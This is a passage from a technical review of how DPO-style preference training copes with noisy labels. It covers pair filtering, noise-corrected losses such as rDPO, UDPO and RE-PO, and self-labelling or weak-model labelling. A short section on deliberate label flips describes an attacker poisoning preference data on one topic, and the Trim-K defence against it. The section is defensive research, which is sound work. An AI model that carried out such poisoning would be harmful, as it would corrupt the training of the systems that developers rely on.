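Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, select pairs that are difficult in this last sense. They subtract the size of the implicit margin from the size of a reward model's margin. A high result means the responses differ clearly in quality but the language model hasn't learned the difference yet. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B did better when trained on the top 40% of pairs by this measure than on pairs chosen by either margin alone. BeeS, by contrast, favours pairs with a large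 implicit margin.

Both rules may work because the data differ. Huang and colleagues calculated implicit margins with the model they were about to train, and a reward model had assigned all their labels. Deng and colleagues used a separate small model, mostly on pairs labelled by people or GPT-4, where a large positive implicit margin helps confirm that the label is right. Huang and colleagues also had to protect their measure from wrong labels, so they used the absolute values of the margins. In one of their pairs, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model's implicit margin favoured the correct one by 5.5. The difference between the absolute values is 0.7. With the signs kept, it would have been 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and this mislabelled pair would have ranked among the best.

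#### The Alignment Data Map

Lee and colleagues use the Alignment Data Map to select prompts before anyone has labelled the responses. They score every response to a prompt, for example by its similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. The average score measures quality, and the variance measures how much the responses differ. They set aside the third of prompts with the highest variance and divide the rest into a high-quality and a low-quality third.

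The table gives AlpacaEval win rates for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length.

| Training prompts | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random third | 13.47% | 4.90% |
| High variance | 8.59% | 4.23% |
| Low variance, low quality | 11.55% | 5.17% |
| Low variance, high quality | 17.73% | 25.24% |
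| All | 18.19% | 17.54% |

The high-variance third did worst, but this may not contradict BeeS, because variance does not depend on the label. The label on a high-variance prompt can pick a much better response or a much worse one, and Deng and colleagues found that these two kinds of pair have opposite effects. Lee and colleagues found that many doubtful labels lie in the high-variance region. One UltraFeedback prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard* and requests a short answer. GPT-4 scored the one correct response, "LaVern Baker", below a response that began with "Cher".

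Low variance did little good unless it was combined with high quality. When Lee and colleagues picked low-variance prompts without regard to quality, the DPO win rate was 13.73%, about the same as for random prompts. Under SimPO, the high-quality third beat the full dataset by a wide margin, but a random third hardly improved on the untrained model's 3.95%, so this setting seems unusually sensitive to the data.

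Because this method selects pairs before they are labelled, it could reduce the number of labels needed. Averaged over three DPO runs, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.19% for a random third of the data, 16.77% for the high-quality third and 18.03% for the full dataset. Interpolating between the random third and the full dataset gives a rough estimate that a developer labelling at random would need about 75 to 83% of the pairs to reach 16.77%, which is a gain of about 2.2 to 2.5. But on MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct, the high-quality third won about as often as the random third, so the gain was close to 1. With Mistral 7B and DPO, the high-quality third had no advantage on AlpacaEval either.

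#### Using small-margin pairs differently

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that pairs with similar responses can harm DPO training. They trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, measured by the gap between the two responses' ratings. Results were worse when the gap was smaller. They attribute this to likelihood displacement, where DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. This can happen when the two responses are so similar that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

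Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps. It then uses the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen response without using the rejected one. The table compares the results for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
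|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Selective DPO | 8.85% | 30.43% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO scored best on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench but worst on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions. It was also sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-controlled win rate from 14.42% to 6.48%. At 1.5, the win rate was 3.80%, about the same as before any preference training.

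Pang and colleagues conclude that small-margin pairs contain a useful signal. Their experiment supports this for the chosen responses but not for the preferences, because supervised fine-tuning does not use the comparison. When two responses have nearly the same rating, fine-tuning on the rejected one might work just as well, in which case the pair would not need a preference label. The extra fine-tuning mainly improved the length-controlled win rate, and Pang and colleagues think it counteracts DPO's tendency toward long responses.

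The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Both find that standard DPO does better without pairs that have the smallest margins or contradict a trained model, but they disagree about whether to discard those pairs or use them in another way. Filtering rules also differ between applied systems. For image understanding, *P²-DPO* (2026) keeps only the middle 95% of pairs, ranked by the reference model's margin. For text recognition, *DharmaOCR* (2026) requires a minimum gap in quality but sets no maximum.

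### Small and noisy, or small and cleaned?

If a filter keeps 6,000 of 60,000 labelled pairs, and a model trained on this smaller, cleaner dataset beats one trained on the full dataset, that is evidence that clean labels are valuable. If the filter removed every error, the 6,000 pairs would carry as much information as 24,000 pairs with a flip rate of 0.25. But the result doesn't show how well a model would do if a developer had collected only 6,000 labels from the start.

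The random subsets are better evidence on that question, and the results are mixed. With 2,000 random pairs, the 3-billion-parameter model did better than with the full dataset on TL;DR and UltraFeedback but 8 points worse on Anthropic-HH. With 6,000 random pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model did 5 to 8 points worse than with the full dataset in three of four settings and about 1 point worse in the fourth. Small noisy datasets did as well as large ones mainly where the large dataset gave poor results.

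The prompt-tag methods in PrefCleanBench are more encouraging. They select prompts without looking at the labels, so there is no reason to expect fewer errors in the pairs they keep. On Anthropic-HH, both versions kept 6,000 prompts, roughly 4% of the total, and beat the full uncleaned dataset. Selecting the prompts before labeling would have reduced the cost of the labels from $108,000 to about $4,000. Without a random subset for comparison, it is unclear whether the tags helped or any 6,000 prompts would have worked as well, but a small noisy dataset was enough in either case. On UltraFeedback, both versions did slightly worse than the full dataset.

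HelpSteer2, with 8,677 training pairs, comes closest to the situation of a developer who has only a few thousand noisy pairs to filter. Eight of the 13 methods lowered its average reward. Majority removal raised it from 6.51 to 6.83, but used six reward models trained on other preference data. The reward-gap method, which trains its filter on the dataset's own labels, raised it by less than 0.04 even at its best setting.

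## Can a change to the loss function make up for wrong labels?

Filtering discards pairs, which hurts a developer who has only a few thousand. The developer can instead keep every pair and change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. Some of these losses apply the same correction to every pair, based on an assumed flip rate. Others estimate during training how likely each label is to be right.

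Ordinary DPO treats every recorded label as correct. For a pair with reward margin $m$, its loss is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows. Most pairs have only one label, so if that label is reversed, the loss on the pair is lowest when the model strongly prefers the worse response. Early in training, correct labels on similar pairs limit this, because changes that raise the margin on the reversed pair tend to lower it on the others. But a large model trained for long enough can learn details specific to the reversed pair and fit the wrong label without raising the loss on other pairs much.

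### Correcting for a known flip rate

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

This is a form of label smoothing, a standard way to stop a classifier from becoming overconfident. With ε = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Above that, the loss rises, which discourages the model from becoming very confident about any label, right or wrong.

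cDPO limits overfitting, but it doesn't undo the distortion that flips cause. Flips already shrink the learned margins, and smoothing shrinks them again. If a fifth of the labels are wrong and the loss also uses ε = 0.2, the average effect is the same as training ordinary DPO with a flip rate of 0.32.

Robust DPO (rDPO), the corrected loss from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

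$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why this works, let $m$ be the margin in favour of the response that a clean label would choose. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is reversed, and $m$ and $-m$ swap places in the formula. The average loss is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m) + \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m).$$

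The $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, and the first fraction equals 1. On average, the rDPO loss on noisy labels therefore equals the DPO loss on clean labels, which is why Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call it unbiased. The cancellation requires the correct value of ε.

The table shows the three losses for a pair with a margin of 1 and a flip rate of 0.2.

| Loss | Label correct | Label reversed | Average over flips |
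|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| cDPO | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| rDPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

The DPO loss would be 0.313 with a clean label, and only rDPO matches this on average. The rDPO loss for a correct label is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313)/0.6 = −0.020, which offsets its larger loss of 1.647 for a reversed label.

### What the correction costs

The rDPO loss is right on average, but it varies more from label to label and can't restore the information lost to wrong labels. In the example, reversing the label changes the DPO loss by 1 and the rDPO loss by 1.67, so the variance rises from 0.16 to 0.44, a factor of 2.8. In general the factor is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is also the number of noisy pairs needed to replace one clean pair.

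*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a second, more flexible preference model to reduce variance. The method addresses the problem that human preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, rather than the problem of wrong labels. When the main model already has the right form, the paper's theorem predicts no reduction in variance, so the method does not make up for the information lost to flipped labels.

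rDPO may also carry a risk of overfitting. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the two corrected losses simplify to

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m, \qquad L_{\text{rDPO}} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

cDPO penalises a large margin in the recorded direction, while rDPO rewards it, and the rDPO loss has no lower limit. On a reversed pair, rDPO therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO does. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that correct labels outnumber reversed ones, so the average update is still better. This averaging works if many pairs share the same few parameters, as in their proof. A large model with a small dataset may be able to fit each pair separately, and rDPO could then fit the wrong labels faster than DPO.

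### The rDPO experiments

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on writing positive film reviews. They gave GPT-2 Large, an early language model, the first 20 tokens of IMDb reviews and had it write four continuations of each. A sentiment classifier served as the gold reward model. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 for training and 2,000 for evaluation, and then reversed labels with a probability of 0.4. The table gives the mean reward after training, out of a maximum of 1.

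| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, standard loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Noisy labels, standard loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Noisy labels, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Noisy labels, rDPO correction | 0.99 | 0.94 |

IPO and SLiC, two other losses without a noise correction, reached 0.82 and 0.90. DPO was also unstable. Its mean reward fell from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400, while rDPO's stayed at 0.99 throughout.

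At a flip rate of 0.4, the 10,000 noisy pairs held only about as much information as 400 clean ones, yet rDPO matched the result from clean labels. Positive sentiment is easy to learn, so 400 clean pairs might have been enough, and the match doesn't mean that rDPO recovered the missing information. The experiment does show that standard DPO failed to use the information that was left. The test also favoured rDPO, because the flips were random and the researchers had set the rate themselves.

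The other experiment used Anthropic-HH with its original labels, so the flip rate was unknown. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rDPO with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best at 0.1. They then measured how often each model's responses beat the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives the percentage improvement in this win rate over the starting model.

| Model | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
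|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 13B Chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

rDPO did best with both models, though its lead was small with GPT-2. They tuned ε for rDPO and reused the value for cDPO, which may have put cDPO at a disadvantage. The best setting, 0.1, is also well below the usual noise estimates of 25 to 30% for this dataset. Many of the wrong labels may not be random flips, in which case no single value of ε describes them.

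### Estimating which labels are wrong

rDPO corrects every pair in the same way, even when the model has good reason to doubt a particular label. Two earlier methods began to treat pairs differently. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes Dr. DPO as a combination of DPO with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to cope with data that differ somewhat from the training set. ROPO reduces the influence of uncertain pairs and alternates between training and filtering.

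Newer methods use the probability of the recorded label. If the model gives the better response a probability of $\sigma(m)$ and labels flip at rate ε, the recorded label has a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)$. Unbiased DPO (UDPO), from Wang, Liu and colleagues, minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which they write without a constant term as

$$L_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^m + a}{e^m + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

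Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same loss two years earlier and rejected it as biased, because its average value over label flips is not the clean DPO loss. Wang and colleagues call it "unbiased" in a different sense, because with enough data and the correct ε, the margin that minimises it is the true one.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the same probability but learn the flip rate during training, separately for each annotator if the data identify them. Each annotator $k$ has a reliability $\eta_k$, the estimated share of their labels that are correct. Training alternates between two steps:

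1. For each label, calculate the probability that it is correct,
$$w = \frac{\eta_k\,\sigma(m)}{\eta_k\,\sigma(m) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-m)}.$$
2. Update the language model with the loss $w\,\ell(m) + (1-w)\,\ell(-m)$, and move each $\eta_k$ toward the average $w$ of that annotator's labels.

Suppose the model disagrees with a label by a margin of 1. The label has a 77% chance of being correct if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, but only a 36% chance if it is 0.6. At 0.6, the update still moves the margin toward the recorded label, but less than a fifth as strongly as at 0.9.

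With a fixed reliability of $1-\varepsilon$, RE-PO applied to DPO makes exactly the same update as UDPO. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the margin toward the recorded label when ε = 0.2. A negative margin means that the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label.

| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO and RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
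| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |

DPO, cDPO and rDPO update the model more strongly the more its preference contradicts a label. UDPO and RE-PO make their largest updates when the contradiction is mild, and they largely ignore a label when the contradiction is strong. This protects the model from reversed labels if it has already learned the right preference from other pairs. If the model's preference is wrong, these losses largely ignore the labels that could correct it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO could fail with a badly misaligned starting model, but they did not see this in their experiments, which started from instruction-tuned models.

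In one UltraFeedback example, RE-PO flagged a likely labeling error, giving the original label a 3.7% chance of being correct. The prompt asks for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both responses give the correct number, 13, but the chosen one then adds a series of made-up texts and classifies some of them wrongly, while the rejected one adds only a short explanation.

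*PLC-DPO* (2026) adds a third possibility to "correct" and "reversed", that the pair is a tie. It mixes the DPO loss, the reversed DPO loss and a tie loss according to how likely each case seems. This suits near-ties better than the first two options alone, since neither label is right when two responses are equally good.

#### Results for UDPO

Wang and colleagues compared UDPO with five other losses and searched for the best settings of each competing method. The table gives win rates against the starting model, judged by GPT-5. For the two smaller models, the rates are averages over Anthropic-HH and TL;DR with 0, 20 and 40% added label flips. The 8B models were trained on UltraFeedback without added flips.

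| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.4% | 65.9% | 65.4% | 56.3% |
| cDPO | 70.7% | 63.6% | 63.1% | 55.1% |
| IPO | 81.8% | 72.0% | 72.7% | 57.8% |
| rDPO | 84.7% | 74.5% | 72.1% | 58.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 85.3% | 76.6% | 65.8% | 56.5% |
| UDPO | 85.9% | 79.4% | 74.3% | 60.6% |

UDPO did best with all four models, and cDPO did worse than DPO with all four. rDPO also did well, and that result is more credible because Wang and colleagues had no reason to favour a competing method. But beating DPO isn't proof that a loss handles wrong labels. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin and has no flip-rate correction, gained 10 points over DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 14.5 for UDPO, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding other weaknesses of DPO.

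Wang and colleagues also prove that UDPO still finds the right solution when a developer overestimates the flip rate, provided that people would always prefer the better response if there were no noise. The ideal margin is then infinite. If the result held without this assumption, a developer could simply choose a high flip rate, but it can fail under the Bradley–Terry model. For a pair with a true margin of 2, the better response wins 88% of clean labels and about 80.5% of labels when the flip rate is 0.1. If the developer sets the assumed flip rate, ε, to 0.2, the loss can model a share of at most 80%, so the learned margin grows without limit. The better response still ranks first, but the size of the margin no longer reflects how strongly people prefer it.

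#### Results for RE-PO

Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to four losses and trained two instruction-tuned models on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. These data do not identify annotators, so RE-PO learned a single reliability value for the whole dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Mistral 7B: standard | Mistral 7B: smoothing | Mistral 7B: RE-PO | Llama 3 8B: standard | Llama 3 8B: smoothing | Llama 3 8B: RE-PO |
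|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight cases, by an average of 3.4 points, though simple label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of them. The largest gain, 7 points for DPO on Mistral, depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues tried seven other combinations of the starting reliability and how fast it updates. All seven beat standard DPO on this measure, but six did so by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. Someone who can't tune the method on the benchmark can more safely expect a gain of 2 or 3 points.

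They also trained on MultiPref, where RE-PO could estimate the reliability of each of 227 annotators. The length-controlled win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. RE-PO estimated that most annotators had a reliability close to 1, but that some were much less reliable.

RE-PO assumes that each pair has one correct label, so a careful annotator with unusual tastes can get a low reliability score. The method may therefore improve its results partly by giving minority preferences less weight.

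Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the language model already predicts clean preferences perfectly. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, they added known amounts of noise to copies of UltraFeedback and treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimates stayed close to the true values for one simulated annotator and for two with different noise rates. Each simulated annotator had labelled a whole copy of the dataset, which makes reliability much easier to estimate than in a small project. If 227 people share 5,000 labels, each provides about 22. Even if a developer could check all 22, the estimate for a person who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

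### When rDPO does worse than DPO

In PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with eight preference-learning algorithms, including rDPO. rDPO had a lower average reward than DPO on all four uncleaned datasets.

| Loss | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| rDPO | 4.240 | 3.656 | 4.900 | 5.811 |

In RE-PO's experiments, rDPO scored 37.3% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 40.8% for DPO. The two scored about the same with Mistral.

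Poor tuning could well explain the PrefCleanBench result. rDPO with a flip rate ε of 0 is identical to DPO, so if Yeh and Li had chosen ε to maximise the average reward, rDPO should have done at least as well as DPO, apart from chance. They list one shared set of training settings and no value of ε. Those settings seem to suit DPO, which had the highest reward of the eight algorithms on three of the four datasets. Wang and colleagues did search for good settings, and in their experiments rDPO beat DPO with all four models, even on UltraFeedback without added flips.

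An unknown flip rate is a problem in practice, and tuning it takes labels. Developers can use noisy held-out pairs, because random flips don't change which of two models has the higher expected accuracy. But at a flip rate of 0.25, the flips halve the expected difference in measured accuracy between the models. With 500 held-out pairs, the standard error of one model's measured accuracy is about 2.2 points, equivalent to 4.5 points on clean labels. A developer with a few thousand pairs may therefore be unable to tell whether setting the flip rate to 0.1 or 0.2 works better.

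The data may also have problems that no value of ε can correct, such as pairs with two harmful responses or a bias toward long answers. When Yeh and Li removed pairs that a majority of their reward models classified as mislabelled before training, rDPO improved on all four datasets, so cleaning was still useful with this loss. Even with cleaned data, rDPO scored below DPO trained on uncleaned data, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main reason rDPO did worse.

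### Deliberate flips

An attacker can choose which labels to reverse. Suppose they reverse 50 of 5,000 labels, all on one topic. The flip rate is 1%, so rDPO with the correct ε adds about 0.01 to each pair's gradient weight and barely changes training. But every label on that topic may be wrong, and UDPO and RE-PO can discount these labels only if the model has learned the right preference elsewhere.

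*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes defences that don't try to identify the reversed labels. The paper studies log-linear models, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of features. Reversing a label there changes the pair's gradient by a fixed amount, which depends on how much the two responses' features differ. A developer can therefore calculate each pair's potential impact before training, without knowing whether its label is right.

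Yang and colleagues' Trim-K method removes the $K$ pairs with the largest potential impact, where $K$ is the developer's estimate of the most labels an attacker could have reversed. Soft-Trim-K gives these pairs less weight instead. They prove an upper bound on how far an attack can move the trained model from one trained with DPO on clean data. The bound has one part for the reversed labels that remain after trimming and another for the clean information that trimming discards.

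The guarantee doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Its explicit limit on the change in the gradient is at least as large as the limit for ordinary DPO, because the harm from discarding clean pairs cancels the benefit. In the experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact pairs. Even without an attack, a developer who sets $K$ to 500 loses a tenth of a 5,000-pair dataset, and the discarded pairs are those whose responses differ most.

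## Can weak or machine-made labels replace most human labels?

Filtering and corrected losses make better use of existing labels but don't add new ones. To get more labels, a developer can have a model do most of the labelling. People label a small seed set of response pairs, and a model trained on that set labels many more. The new pairs cost little because a language model can write both responses. The developer then removes or down-weights the pairs on which the labelling model is least confident before training the final model.

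Machine-made labels can be more accurate than the human seed labels used to train the labelling model. Randomly flipped seed labels partly cancel out when the model fits one pattern to thousands of pairs, so it may be right about a new pair more often than a single annotator. But it will also repeat any bias that the seed labels share. Like the judges that clean existing datasets, a labelling model may also have learned about preferences from earlier data, and the labels in that data count toward the total number used.

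### Spreading 2,000 labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, use the model in training as its own labeller. They started from a version of Mistral 7B that could follow instructions but had no preference training. Their seed was 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, or 3.3% of the dataset. After DPO on the seed, they ran three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. Each round had three steps:

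1. The current model writes two responses to each prompt.
2. The response with the higher implicit reward becomes the chosen one. The reference for this reward is the model from before the seed training, so the winner is the response whose probability has risen more since then.
3. DPO trains the model on the new pairs, with softened labels for the 10% that look least certain.

The softened labels use the cDPO loss with ε = 0.1. A model's confidence is a poor check on labels that nearly the same model has just produced, so Kim and colleagues estimate what a more strongly trained model would predict. They do this by extrapolating the change in outputs from the reference model to the current model.

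The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench. PairRM is a public reward model.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.58% | 4.72% | 6.34 |
| DPO on the 2,000 seed pairs | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| Three rounds, model's own labels | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |
| Three rounds, PairRM's labels | 11.87% | 9.46% | 6.98 |
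| Three rounds, labels from prompting the model to judge | 9.28% | 9.18% | 6.67 |
| Zephyr 7B β, all of UltraFeedback | 11.75% | 10.03% | 6.87 |

With 2,000 labels, the method beat Zephyr, a public model trained on about 60,000. Other developers built Zephyr from the same base model and never trained it on its own responses, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. The PairRM row is a closer comparison because only the source of the labels and the softening differ. Softening made little difference, since the length-controlled win rate without it was still 14.4%.

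Some of the improvement probably comes from longer answers. Compared with DPO on the seed data, the raw win rate rose by 13.5 points and the length-controlled win rate by 6.4. For Llama 3 8B, the raw rate rose by 9.5 points and the length-controlled rate by less than 1. The choice of seed data also matters. After two rounds, three randomly chosen seed sets of 2,000 pairs gave length-controlled win rates of 16.2%, 13.8% and 16.4%.

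It may seem odd that a model can improve by training on its own labels, which contain no new information about what anyone prefers. Each label tells the model to move further in the direction that the seed training started, and the new prompts apply that change to many more topics. If this is the explanation, a better seed should lead to a better final model. The length-controlled win rates after two rounds fit it:

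| Seed pairs (approximate) | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the seed | 7.85% | 7.68% | 9.03% | 11.37% |
| Seed plus two rounds of self-labelling | 10.36% | 12.36% | 16.23% | 18.52% |

Self-labelling from 1,000 labels beat DPO on 6,000, about a sixfold gain in data efficiency on this measure. The seed labels clearly helped, because the final result improved as their number rose. The procedure can also work without seed labels if the model has already learned enough. Kim and colleagues started from Mistral 7B Instruct, used the difference between that model and its base version to choose the labels, and raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.1% to 11.6%.

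The paper describes the seed labels as human-annotated, but they come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. GPT-4 also judges both benchmarks, so the experiment shows that 2,000 labels from one judge can greatly improve a model's scores from that judge. Crowdworker labels would be a harder test. With a flip rate of 0.25, 2,000 of them would be only as informative as 500 clean ones, and self-labelling would spread any bias the crowdworkers shared to 58,000 new pairs.

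### Weighting labels by a weak model's confidence

In March 2026, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, gave the labelling to a separate and much smaller model. They trained OPT with 125 million parameters, or Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion, as a reward model on the human-labelled share of a dataset. This weak model then scored the remaining pairs, and a larger model trained on its labels. Each pair's loss has the weight

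$$C = 2\sigma(m) - 1,$$

where $m$ is the margin between the weak model's two scores. A margin of 0 gives a weight of 0, a margin of 1 gives 0.46, and a margin of 3 gives 0.91, so near-ties hardly affect training.

The table compares this method, using human labels on 30% of the pairs, with standard DPO, using human labels on all of them. Each figure is the percentage of test prompts on which a public reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the same model's response before preference training.

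| Dataset | OPT 1.3B: all human labels | OPT 1.3B: 30% human labels | Qwen 2.5 7B: all human labels | Qwen 2.5 7B: 30% human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, harmless | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Anthropic-HH, helpful | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Anthropic-HH, both | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| TL;DR | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

The weak labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Afzali and colleagues also report that 20% of the human labels scored higher than the full set, by 70.3 to 69.7. Each result comes from a single run, so a lead of 0.6 points is weak evidence of a difference.

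A fifth of Anthropic-HH is still a large seed. Afzali and colleagues equate it with 34,000 pairs, which is a fifth of the full dataset, but they removed long conversations before training, which left 70,781 pairs. A fifth of those is about 14,000 and 30% is about 21,000. At $0.67 per label, these seeds would cost roughly $9,500 and $14,200. They are 7 and 11 times as large as the seed in *Spread Preference Annotation*. With 10% of the data, or about 7,000 pairs, the 125-million-parameter model agreed with the human labels on 56.7% of new pairs, compared with 61.9% when it had 30%. The results therefore provide little evidence about what a developer with 2,000 labels could expect.

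#### How a poor annotator could match people

Agreement of about 62% looks too low for weak labels to replace human ones, but some of the disagreements are human errors. If a quarter of the human labels are random flips and the weak model is wrong on a share $e$ of pairs, the two agree with probability

$$0.75(1-e) + 0.25e = 0.75 - 0.5e.$$

Agreement of 62% then implies that the weak model is wrong 26% of the time, almost the same as the human annotators.

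Confidence weighting gives the weak labels a further advantage, because the human-labelled pairs all had full weight. Without weighting, weak and human labels did about equally well. Averaged over the Anthropic-HH data, OPT 1.3B scored 66.7 with weak labels and 65.7 with human labels, and Qwen 7B scored 60.8 and 60.4. Keeping only the 30% of pairs with the most confident weak labels raised the weak-label scores to 70.0 for OPT and 66.9 for Qwen. The same selection might have helped the human labels just as much, since filtering often improves DPO whatever the source of the labels.

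Another comparison raises doubts about the measure itself. An earlier method, from Leitian Tao and Yixuan Li (2025), trains the small model with DPO and uses its implicit rewards to label pairs. Afzali and colleagues found that these labels agreed with the human ones on only 52 to 53% of Anthropic-HH pairs. Yet a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them scored 81.4, compared with 78.8 for human labels, and a 13-billion-parameter OPT model scored 56.7, compared with 56.9. If nearly random labels do as well as human ones, the score must depend heavily on something other than the labels. The starting point may be one such factor, because each large model was first fine-tuned, before DPO, on the responses that its own labels marked as chosen. Poor labels could produce a worse starting model, which is easier to improve on.

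The weak model's only preference training was on the human labels already counted, and it otherwise relies on general pre-training. This makes it easier to count the human labels behind its output than for methods that use an already trained judge model.

### Learning from two weak responses

"Weak" can describe the responses instead of the labels. A label is wrong if it favours the worse response, so a pair of poor responses ranked in the correct order has no label noise.

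In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by learning from a pair of responses that are both worse than what it can already write. They attribute the improvement to the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response would teach the model to imitate something worse than its own output. Preference training can instead teach it what makes the chosen response better than the rejected one, and the model may extend that improvement beyond the quality of either.

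Their simplest experiment defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading. Preferring two headings to three lowered the average to 1.1, and when both responses had three, it stayed at about 6. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that the pairs set the direction of the change without limiting its size.

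A second experiment used ordinary responses to 50,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the chosen responses, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on its own responses instead lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the chosen and rejected responses swapped lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but no chosen response was better than what the model could already write.

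#### Replacing GPT-4o's labels with model size

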